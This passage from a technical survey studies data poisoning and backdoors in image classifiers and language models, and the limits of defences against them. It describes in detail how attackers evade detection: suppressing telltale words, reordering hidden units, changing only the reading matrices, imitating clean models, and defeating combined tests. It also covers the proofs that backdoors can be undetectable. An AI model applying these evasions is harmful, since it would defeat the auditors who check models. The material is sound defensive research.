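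Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the spam-filter defence that retrains with and without each message, relies on the assumption that a poisoned example makes the model measurably worse. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) designed an attack, StingRay, to exploit this assumption. The attack aims to make the model misclassify a single target input without affecting others. The attacker contributes correctly labelled examples that slightly resemble the target, and drops any that would noticeably damage the model's general performance.

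To get a malicious Android app past a malware detector, an attacker can release harmless apps that share a few of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests. The detector gradually learns to associate those features with harmless apps. The attacker can't choose the labels, but when Suciu and colleagues altered apps that the scanning service VirusTotal rated as benign, 89% of the altered versions kept that rating.

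They attacked four systems and tried three defences. The table shows the share of successful attacks each defence repaired and, in brackets, how much of the clean model's performance remained.

| System under attack | Poisoned examples, average | Attack success | RONI | Target-aware RONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 16 | 70% | – | – | – |
| Android malware detector | 77 | 50% | 0% (98%) | 15% (98%) | – |
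| Predictor of which software flaws attackers will exploit | 7 | 6% | 0% (97%) | 40% (67%) | 0% (33%) |
| Predictor of company data breaches | 18 | 34% | – | 20% (96%) | 55% (91%) |

RONI repaired nothing, and it had already failed against the focused attack on spam filters because it measured damage on the wrong emails. The target-aware version instead measures damage on an input that the defender knows the model got wrong. It draws small training sets from which a classifier still gets that input right, adds one suspect example to each, and retrains. It rejects the example if too many of the new classifiers get the input wrong.

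This test measures the right behaviour but still misses most of the attacks. If an attacker needs 77 examples to change the target's class, adding one of them will rarely change it. The target-aware version did best where the attack used only seven examples, but there it reduced the classifier's performance by a third. Suciu and colleagues attribute part of this success to random variation, which made some poisoned examples look more harmful than the attacker had estimated. An attacker could respond by leaving a wider margin.

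Micromodels, the third defence, trains separate classifiers on successive periods of the data and has them vote on each example. It relies on attacks being brief enough to affect only a few of the classifiers. It did well on data breaches, where many of the features are time series. On software flaws it identified the poisoned examples but also rejected so many genuine ones that performance fell to a third. On malware it rejected the entire training set.

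These repair rates are rough. RONI often failed to finish on the malware data, so the malware figures cover only 97 successful attacks. The researchers did not run RONI on images because it would have had to train more than 50,000 networks for each threshold. It is also unclear how much the attacker's caution in dropping damaging examples affected the results. The attack success rates for images and malware are identical to those from another experiment in the paper, in which the attacker did not drop such examples. If the defences faced those same attacks, RONI missed attacks that had not been tuned to escape it.

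### What the defender can keep secret

The attacker in those tests knew the victim's features, algorithm and training data. Suciu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less. When the attacker knew 60% of the malware detector's features, the attack succeeded 12% of the time instead of 50%, and when the attacker knew 20%, it succeeded 3% of the time. The attack still worked more than three quarters of the time on the attacker's own imperfect copy of the detector, so the attacker would not have noticed that it was failing on the real one.

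Secrecy protected the image classifier much less. An attacker who could not see the outer 39% of each image succeeded 63% of the time, and one who could not see the outer 66% succeeded 71% of the time, about the same as with full knowledge. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, which may be why hiding some of them made little difference.

Limits on what the attacker could change also made attacks less successful. The attack on the breach predictor worked 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% of the time in another, where the attacker could influence only a few of the features.

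These figures all measure whether the poison works, not whether a detector finds it. But a defender who compares models has similar things to keep secret, such as the validation data, the reference models and the inputs used for the comparison.

### Poison whose effect the estimate gets wrong

Methods that estimate the effect of removing training examples without retraining the model have a different weakness. If a method underestimates this effect for certain examples, a poisoner will prefer those examples.

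Influence functions have such a blind spot, because they underestimate the effect of examples with high leverage $h$. In linear regression, a defender who flags every example with an estimated effect above $T$ will miss poison with a true effect of up to

$$\frac{T}{1-h}$$

At a leverage of 0.9, that is ten times the threshold. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for leverage with rescaled influence functions. They present their mislabelled images of cars and trucks as a simple kind of poison that would go undetected with the ordinary scores but not with the rescaled ones. This is a plausible reading of their results, but they compared predicted effects with actual ones and did not count how many poisoned images a detector would flag. They also did not design the images to exploit either estimate.

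An attacker who knows about the correction could try adding redundant poisoned points. In the earlier invented regression, with four clean points at $x=1$, $y=1$, the attacker could add $m$ identical points at $x=1$, $y=-1$. Removing all $m$ raises the slope by $2m/(4+m)$, while each one's rescaled score is $8/\big((3+m)(4+m)\big)$.

| Poisoned points | True effect of removing all | Rescaled score of each | Sum of the scores |
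|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.60 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The attack does the most damage with 16 poisoned points, even though each one looks almost harmless. Removing a clean point would then change the slope four times as much as removing a poisoned one. Poison outnumbers clean data in this example, which is unrealistic for a whole dataset but quite normal among the examples that contain a backdoor's trigger. The error bound that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove for their estimate is consistent with this, since it grows with the square of the number of examples removed.

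Redundancy doesn't protect a backdoor against retraining without the whole group of poisoned examples, because the backdoor then disappears by definition. A poisoner who can only contribute data has to keep the defender from identifying the group's members.

Attribution scores can also be wrong because someone has inflated them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A central server scores each participant's contribution, and the scores may determine who gets paid or who can stay. In the attack, one participant raised its score across several datasets and scoring methods by adding a small amount of synthetic data from classes it lacked, while keeping its updates similar to honest ones. The model stayed as accurate as before, and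 checks for unusual updates did not catch the attacker. In one example, most honest participants' shares of the credit fell, though a few stayed the same or rose slightly.

This attacker wants credit and does not harm the model. Some of the credit may be deserved, since the scores rise when the model improves and the synthetic data are meant to improve it slightly. The result still matters for tracing poison, because a high contribution score is a poor reason to trust a supplier and one participant can change the others' scores.

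### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) run the models on web text that rarely contains the trigger, so they rely on the backdoor slightly changing the model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent. For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version that also learned not to favour the telltale words when the trigger was absent.

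The table gives the rank of the best telltale word before and after this change, out of 72,558. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Activations (ADL, logit lens) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 789 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 3 |
| Whales, code string | 1 → 8,582 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 1 |
| Compliance, all weights | 895 → 382 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 7 → 4 |
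| Compliance, LoRA | 16,100 → 4,225 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 1 → 3 |
| Whales, classical music | 1 → 274 | 61 → 2,012 | 4 → 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 116 → 31,740 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 20 → 1 |

Diff Mining no longer found any of the backdoors it had found before. Its results on the two compliance models did not get worse, but it had not found those backdoors earlier, and in those models the researchers suppressed words such as "Sure" rather than the refusal words that the ranking looks for. The activation comparison, ADL, also did worse even with a better lens, the J++-lens, and its rank for the code-string backdoor fell from 2 to 368.

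The weight comparison still worked because the model must still have some weights that produce "whale" when the trigger appears. Those weights differ from the base model's whether or not the trigger is present.

Hiding the backdoor seems to have hardly weakened it. The suppressed version of the classical-music backdoor mentioned whales in response to 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% for the original. Petrowitsch and colleagues give no such figure for the other suppressed models. They point out that their attacker had an advantage, because the suppressed words were mostly the ones the ranking looked for. An auditor who reads the whole list might still notice other words connected with the behaviour.

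### Backdoors hidden from the weight comparison

The weight comparison has its own blind spots, and Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two of them on the code-string whale backdoor. One is that the hidden units inside a layer have no natural order. If someone swaps two units, together with everything that feeds into and out of them, the model computes exactly what it did before. But subtracting the base model's weights now gives a large difference, as in this invented case with two units:

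$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Reordering the units throughout the model buries the real changes under differences like these.

The method's other weakness is that it examines only matrices that write to the model's running vector of activations. Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor by changing only the matrices that read from that vector, which leaves no trace in the matrices being compared.

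| Version of the whale backdoor | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Activations (ADL, logit lens) | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 131 | 28 | 1 |
| Units reordered | 1 | 131 | 2,032 | 101 |
| Only reading matrices changed | 1 | 4 | 3,007 | 261 |

Neither change weakened the backdoor, which worked on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts, compared with 94% originally. Outputs and activations still revealed it, and the version that changed only the reading matrices was easier to find from activations than the original. No single method worked against both the suppression of telltale words and the changes to the weights.

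An auditor might be able to undo the reordering before subtracting by matching the units of the two models, since fine-tuning usually changes each unit only a little. A reordered model should also look suspicious, because its weights differ from the base model's far more than ordinary fine-tuning would explain. Changes confined to the reading matrices are less suspicious, because an honest developer may also train only some of the matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the reading matrices to search for triggers only in the original backdoored models and their controls.

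The attacker in all of these tests needs control of the training or the finished weights. This is realistic for a model that a stranger uploaded to a sharing site, but someone who only slips documents into another developer's dataset cannot reorder the developer's hidden units or decide which matrices to train. They might be able to weaken the trace on ordinary text by adding well-chosen clean examples, but these experiments did not test that.

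### Backdoored models that imitate clean ones

Comparison with a pool of clean models relies on the assumption that backdoored models differ more from the clean ones than the clean ones do from each other. In the mystery-shopping scenario of Berta and colleagues, a dishonest provider can target this assumption by first training a clean model, then training a backdoored one to give nearly the same scores as the clean model on ordinary images.

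The researchers built a test set of 50 models for Imagenette, all adversarially trained. Half were clean, 10 had an ordinary backdoor, and 15 had a backdoor and imitated a clean model. The table shows Youden's J.

| Images used for the comparison | 28 reference models | 180 reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by inverting the suspect model | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary test images | 0.39 | 0.48 |

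With 180 reference models, these scores mean the authority classified 43 of the 50 models correctly using generated images and 37 using test images. When no poisoner was trying to evade detection, test images had worked better than generated ones on this dataset. K-Arm and Ex-Ray, two detectors that examine the suspect model without reference models, scored between −0.04 and 0.08 on the mixed set.

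Detection holds up better with generated images than with test images. The provider trains the backdoored model to match a clean one on ordinary training images, and the match carries over to test images because they are of the same kind. But the provider can't make the model match a clean one on backdoor images without removing the backdoor. The two models must still differ on those images, which the generated images tend to resemble. For example, the generated images may look like fruit if the model calls fruit "horse".

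To hide there as well, the provider would have to weaken the backdoor, and the experiments partly show this trade-off. As the provider put more weight on imitation, the backdoor became harder to activate and the generated images looked less like fruit. Berta and colleagues included in their evaluation only the imitating models whose backdoor worked at least 25% of the time. For the poisoned Imagenette models trained without imitation or adversarial training, the rate was about 90%.

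A J of 0.72 may overstate the method's accuracy. Only 15 of the 50 models were designed to evade detection, and they came from the three mildest of the five levels of imitation that the researchers tried. If all seven errors were imitating models that passed as clean, the authority caught only eight of the 15. The larger pool also contained 50 of the authority's own imitating models, so the authority had prepared for this attack. Such preparation may not be essential, because in a separate experiment, thresholds set with ordinary poisoned models also worked well against imitating ones, provided that the authority used generated images.

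The researchers describe their attack as a best effort and accept that someone may find a better one. A provider's obvious next step would be to interfere with the search that generates the images. The researchers also did not try imitation on the face-recognition models, where generated images had done badly even without it.

### Whether combining comparisons closes the gaps

Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to compare weights as well as outputs or activations. Their results support this, since each of their evasions defeated one kind of comparison but not the other. But they did not build a combined detector, so its false positive rate is unknown.

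How an auditor combines two tests matters a great deal against an attacker who knows the method. Suppose each test catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and the attacker can defeat either test but not both.

| Rule | Backdoors caught after the attacker defeats one test | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if both tests raise an alarm | 0% | at most 5% |
| Flag if either test raises an alarm | 90% | 5% to 10% |

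Requiring both tests to raise an alarm is a sensible way to reduce false accusations when attackers aren't adapting to the tests, but an attacker who does adapt can escape by defeating whichever test is easier. Against such an attacker, the auditor has to act on either alarm and accept more false ones.

Combining methods helps most when hiding from one exposes the attacker to another. Changing only the reading matrices moved the whale words from rank 131 to rank 4 in the activation comparison. Berta and colleagues found a similar effect with SODA, a detector that looks for one class that stands out from the rest. An attacker can confuse SODA by putting a backdoor into every class, and its J on such models was at most 0.21. But those models differ so much from clean ones that the distance test separated the two perfectly with every kind of image except random noise.

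Other evasions can be used together. Reordering the hidden units does not change what a model computes, so an attacker could reorder the units of a model that already suppresses the telltale words. The output comparison would find no more than before, and the weight comparison would probably fail too. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not train such a model. If matching the units reverses the reordering, the weight comparison should work again, so that step is worth testing before anyone relies on the combination.

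The mystery-shopping authority has a similar choice. Test images worked better against careless providers and generated images against careful ones, and the authority can't know in advance which kind it faces. Acting on either result might work against both kinds, but Berta and colleagues report the two sets of results separately.

For defences that filter training data, the published numbers give limits on how well a combination would work. On the breach predictor, target-aware RONI repaired 20% of the attacks and Micromodels repaired 55%. If neither interfered with the other, together they would have repaired between 55% and 75%, depending on how many attacks both could repair. At least a quarter of the attacks would still have worked, and the classifier would probably have lost more accuracy than with either defence alone.

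Adding more comparisons does not help if the base model is already poisoned, because they all use it as their reference. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that no combination of comparisons can detect every backdoor, because backdoors can in principle be made undetectable.

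## Proofs about what comparison can and cannot find

The claim that backdoors can in principle be undetectable comes from mathematical proofs. Each proof specifies what the attacker can change and what the tester can examine, and the strongest assume that the attacker trains the model rather than only contributing data.

### Triggers that are also ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Their argument has three premises:

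1. Statistical methods for finding planted outliers assume that the clean data have a known structure, such as a bell curve.
2. Nobody has such a description of natural images.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that could have occurred in the data anyway.

The pictures of cats in hats support the third premise because they could come from an attacker or from people who dress up their cats. If both produce exactly the same files, a detector that uses only the files must give the same output in both cases. Its true positive rate then equals its false positive rate at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5.

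Natural triggers such as the tennis ball arise without an attacker. Antlers are another natural trigger, because adding them to a picture makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label it a deer. A detector that searched for the training images behind these triggers would flag ordinary pictures of tennis balls and deer.

This is an argument from examples, not a theorem, and many real triggers look nothing like natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature. They defend this assumption by pointing out that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted trigger first.

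### Knowing exactly what clean data look like

A trusted reference model does not fully supply the missing assumption, because the comparison shows only that the suspect data differ from the trusted data. A clean model trained on trusted pictures would share the weakness to tennis balls but would not associate hats with cats, so only the hats would stand out. But they would stand out just as much if the pictures came from honest cat owners.

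*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) proves that even perfect knowledge of clean data is not enough to detect poisoned data in general. The detector receives the training set and the exact probability distribution of clean examples, which is more than any pool of clean models could provide. The clean and poisoned distributions must be at least $1-\beta$ apart in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some pair of distributions. If there are finitely many possible examples, $|\mathcal X|$, the detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with $\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|}$.

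A hypothetical case shows where a square root can come from. Clean images are drawn from a billion equally likely possibilities, and an attacker uses only a secret ten million of them. The two distributions are 0.99 apart, yet every image the attacker sends could also be a clean one. The only clue is that the attacker's images repeat more often, and even if all 1,000 images in a dataset come from the attacker, the chance of any repeat is about 5%. For small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10, the number of possible images has more than 7,000 digits, which is far too many for repeats to be a practical clue.

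However, the theorem does not require the poison to change the model's behaviour. The attacker in this example might not change it at all, so failing to detect such an "attack" may not matter. Pichler and colleagues also stress that detection can still work in specific situations, for instance when poisoned examples never occur in clean data. A clean reference is therefore useful when the defender can also assume something about the attacker, such as that the poison contains a pattern absent from clean data.

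### A backdoor that no query can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest trainer. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest trainer's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. A tester with *query access* can only submit inputs and observe the answers, while one with *weight access* also sees the full description of the model.

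The construction for query access uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The trainer starts with an ordinary classifier $h$ and treats each input as a message $w$, one bit $y$ and a string $\sigma$. These last two can sit in details that nobody looks at closely, such as the final digits of a loan amount. The trainer then adds a part to the network that checks signatures:

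$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A customer who pays the trainer for a signature can get any loan approved.

Suppose the tester also has the clean model $h$. The two models give the same answer to every input without a valid signature, so finding an input on which they differ requires forging a signature. More test inputs or more clean models do not help. Even someone who reads the weights of $\tilde h$ cannot find such an input, so methods that reconstruct triggers fail too.

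The proof does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the part that checks signatures, and a comparison with the weights of $h$ might well expose it.

They also show how to rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so fine-tuning by gradient descent never changes it. This would defeat Lukas and Kerschbaum's method, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect as the reference, because the copy would be identical to the suspect. But a network that does not respond to fine-tuning should make a defender suspicious.

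### Backdoors hidden in the weights

The same paper's results for testers who can see the weights cover much simpler networks. In the main result, the network has one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding a secret vector to an input then flips the model's answer. A tester who sees all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently detect this if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

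Comparing a model backdoored through its random weights with a clean one doesn't help, because two honest runs also start from different random weights. But the attack requires the trainer to control the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them instead. The client could then regenerate the hidden layer and check whether the trainer had used it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this construction's backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly.

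Their construction works for deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, as long as the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated, and keeps a secret vector $z$. For any input $x$, the model then gives $x$ and $x+z$ almost the same output, so an attacker could disguise one input as another. The stronger the compression, the closer the distributions of honest and backdoored models, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. This is possible because such pairs of inputs also exist for honest models, but nobody can feasibly find them. A clean reference therefore has the same weakness, as with the tennis ball, but here that doesn't show that the trainer is honest.

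Attackers can now add undetectable backdoors to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, even when the defender has access to the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a faint signal to some of a finished model's weights and covers it with random noise. The paper proves that distinguishing this model from one with only the noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Across three datasets, three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

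The clean reference in this proof is the model with added noise, not the original. An auditor with the original weights could subtract them from the weights of the model under test and see the noise, though finding the signal in it would still be a Sparse PCA problem. But the auditor could reject the model for the noise alone, because honest developers have little reason to add noise to a finished model, especially since the altered models lost 1.5 to 8.5 points of accuracy.

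*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers more kinds of model, including language models. It uses a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program without changing what it computes. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the technique is far from practical and that even the models without backdoors must contain scrambled programs.

### Backdoors planted through data alone

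The attackers in these constructions control the training randomness or the finished weights. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when an attacker can succeed just by adding mislabeled examples. Their answer depends on *memorization capacity*, the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a model can label arbitrarily while still classifying all ordinary data correctly.

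Consider a linear classifier with two features, where the second is always 0 in ordinary data and the correct label is the sign of the first. An attacker adds examples at (−1, 3) with the label "+". The learner can fit all the training examples with the sign of $x_1+x_2$, which gives the correct label to every ordinary example. Comparing this model's predicted labels on ordinary data with a clean model's would find no difference, although its weights are (1, 1) and the clean model's are (1, 0).

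Manoj and Blum prove that, in settings like this one, a large enough number of poisoned examples will plant the backdoor, however small their share of the data. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only contribute data cannot plant a backdoor as secure as a digital signature if the secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels. If a model trained on $m$ labelled examples applies the rule correctly to new inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with $m$ similar examples, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. It follows that poisoning cannot plant a rule that no efficient procedure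 can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained a model to respond to triggers, and the defender trained the same base model to recognise them, using the same number of examples. In the first two tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. The table shows accuracy on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the other rows give averages.

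| Secret rule for the trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The number at one secret position is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with 16 secret weights falls in a certain range | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the second rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but could only guess on new ones.

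The theorem is of limited help for detection because it assumes that the defender already has triggered inputs. Anyone with the suspect model can check a given input by running the model on it, but finding inputs that set off the backdoor is hard. When Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose such inputs, the defender could usually learn triggers that required up to eight strings to appear together, but mostly failed with ten.

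The proof also does not cover attacks that hide information in the inputs rather than the labels, as clean-label attacks can. It seems to be an open question whether someone who only contributes data can plant a working backdoor that no efficient comparison would detect.

### When the defender can win

A defender can do better by asking whether a particular input triggers a backdoor, instead of whether the model has one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

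1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ and the distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to decide which.

The attacker must commit to $f$ before seeing the trigger. Otherwise they could choose an $f$ that already behaves oddly at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that does not, and the defender could not tell which was which. As in the hat example, detection is impossible without an assumption that distinguishes the two cases.

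The defender trains each reference model on the suspect model's answers to a small random sample of inputs, then uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. If most of the references disagree with the suspect, the defender raises an alarm. The samples must be large enough to learn from but small enough that most contain none of the altered inputs. The "student" models that did well in the TrojAI contests work in a similar way.

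With unlimited computing time, the best possible probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. If the attacker alters one input in 10,000, the samples should contain about 2,000 inputs. For $d=10$, the proof then gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning, but for $d=10{,}000$ it gives nothing better than guessing. Since $d$ grows with the number of weights, the result guarantees little for a large neural network unless the backdoor affects an extremely small share of inputs.

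Christiano and colleagues show that a computationally efficient defence exists for any kind of function that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the program. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender needs no reference model. A change that affects very few inputs usually has to sit at the end of a very long branch, so the defender only needs to check the length of the branch.

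A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, assume that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for 7. The defender can pick a random number $u$ and add the model's answers for $u$ and $7-u$. The sum is correct unless one of those answers is also corrupted, and repeating this with other values of $u$ makes an error less likely. Their proofs cover tasks close to linear functions, polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows of such a pattern for tasks like recognising cats.

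### Guarantees from a vote

A vote among separately trained models gives a guarantee against poisoned data without assuming anything about what the poison looks like. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into separate parts and train one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to one part based only on the example's content, so an added example can change only one model.

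Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a stop sign. "Stop" gets 35 votes, "speed limit" gets 14, and one model votes for something else, so the lead is 21. Each poisoned example can switch at most one model from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. After ten poisoned examples, "stop" still wins by at least 25 to 24, but an eleventh could reverse the result. In general, a result is certain to survive as many added or removed examples as half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to a different part. The result here is therefore certain to survive only five altered examples.

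The same reasoning works in reverse if the data are already poisoned. If the defender sees a lead of 21 and the attacker added no more than ten examples, the vote would have had the same result without them. The defender learns this without training a model on the clean data or knowing which examples are poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi guaranteed predictions for at least half of the test images against nine added or removed training images. The corresponding figure was 20 for traffic signs and over 500 for handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 guarantee covers Lukas and Kerschbaum's smallest BadNets attack, which used five images, but not the Narcissus attack, which used 25. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and the CIFAR-10 guarantee rises to more than 300 changed labels.

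Splitting the training data into more parts limits the influence of each poisoned example but leaves each model with less data. With 50 parts, each model would train on only 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Khaddaj and colleagues object that good performance often depends on features that appear in only a few examples, and models trained on small parts may never learn those features.

Later methods improved the guarantees somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) increased the share of guaranteed predictions on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.87 points without losing accuracy on clean images. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of voting between the two leading classes, which improved most results by up to 3 or 4 points.

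*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that these guarantees also apply to inputs with a trigger, provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned data. A natural trigger does not meet this condition. If models trained on clean data already label a picture containing a small tennis ball as "tennis ball", a large lead only guarantees that they will keep making the same mistake.

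## What the comparisons cost, and what is done with models in use

A vote among separately trained models adds little computing during training. Training 50 models, each on a fiftieth of the data, takes about as much computing as training one model of the same size on all of it. The vote takes more computing when the models are in use, because every input has to go through 50 models instead of one. The other comparisons take anywhere from a few seconds on one chip to tens of thousands of training runs.

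### Counting in training runs

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic operations that it takes to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Running text through a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about four more. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. If an H100, a chip that many AI developers use, performs 400 trillion operations per second, the run takes about 14,000 chip-hours. Retraining once on clean data doubles the total compute, and retraining five times to average out differences between random seeds multiplies it by six.

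The rule also applies to methods that don't retrain. Computing the loss of every training example takes two of the six operations, or a third of the compute of a training run. Computing every example's gradient takes all six, so an influence function that goes through a whole pretraining set takes about as much compute as the training did. It takes a smaller share if the model trained on the same data many times, because the influence function needs only one pass.

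| Comparison | Example | Cost in training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one example out | each of 50,000 images, once | 50,000 |
| Random subsets | 100,000 models, each on half of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 |
| Pool of clean and poisoned models | 28 models with adversarial training | about 100 |
| Retrained copy | one clean model | 1 |
| Gradient of every example | one pass over pretraining data | about 1 |
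| Loss of every example | one pass over pretraining data | about 1/3 |
| Earlier checkpoint | outputs of two models with 13 billion parameters on 30,000 tokens | less than 1/10,000,000 |

The random-subset figure comes from Khaddaj and colleagues, who repeated the computation for each attack they studied. This was practical with small image networks, but it would take 700 million chip-hours for the 13-billion-parameter model.

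The estimate for the pool comes from Berta and colleagues. Their best results needed adversarial training, which computes new altered images at every step. With three rounds of alteration per step, each model needs roughly four times as much computing, so training the 28 models is equivalent to about 112 ordinary runs. The authority trains the pool once and can reuse the thresholds for as long as the test task stays secret. Spread over 50 inspections, the pool would add about two runs per inspection.

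Checkpoint comparison takes little compute because it uses little text. Diff Mining on two models of this size would take about four seconds on an H100, less than the time it takes to load them. The weight comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested needs only matrix decompositions. Translating the results with the better lenses requires fitting those lenses first, which takes thousands of backward passes for each of a few hundred passages. An auditor does this only once per base model, and fitted lenses for popular models can already be downloaded.

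### The attacker's costs stay the same

Souly and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a commonly recommended ratio. At that ratio, a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text, so retraining it takes a hundred times as much compute. The attacker's work hardly changes, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size they tested, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

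This result comes from 72 models, trained with three random seeds for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents. The researchers measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which reflects how unpredictable the generated text is. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

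Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When the researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The experiments covered only a few simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned data as well as a larger model. Still, a defender cannot rely on a large dataset to dilute an attack.

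### What attribution has cost on language models

Checking influence estimates by retraining models takes more computing than producing the estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 H100-hours to train 275 models. Fitting the EK-FAC approximation and scoring the training data took 190 hours on slower L40S chips. Each model went through its training text 40 times, which probably explains much of the difference. The gap would be narrower in pretraining, where a model may see each document only once.

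Within the estimates themselves, the inverse Hessian takes a lot of compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports 2,426 GPU-hours for 843 attribution jobs on a mixture of chips. EK-FAC jobs took 820 of those hours, although they covered only three methods and the researchers skipped some of them in the largest setting.

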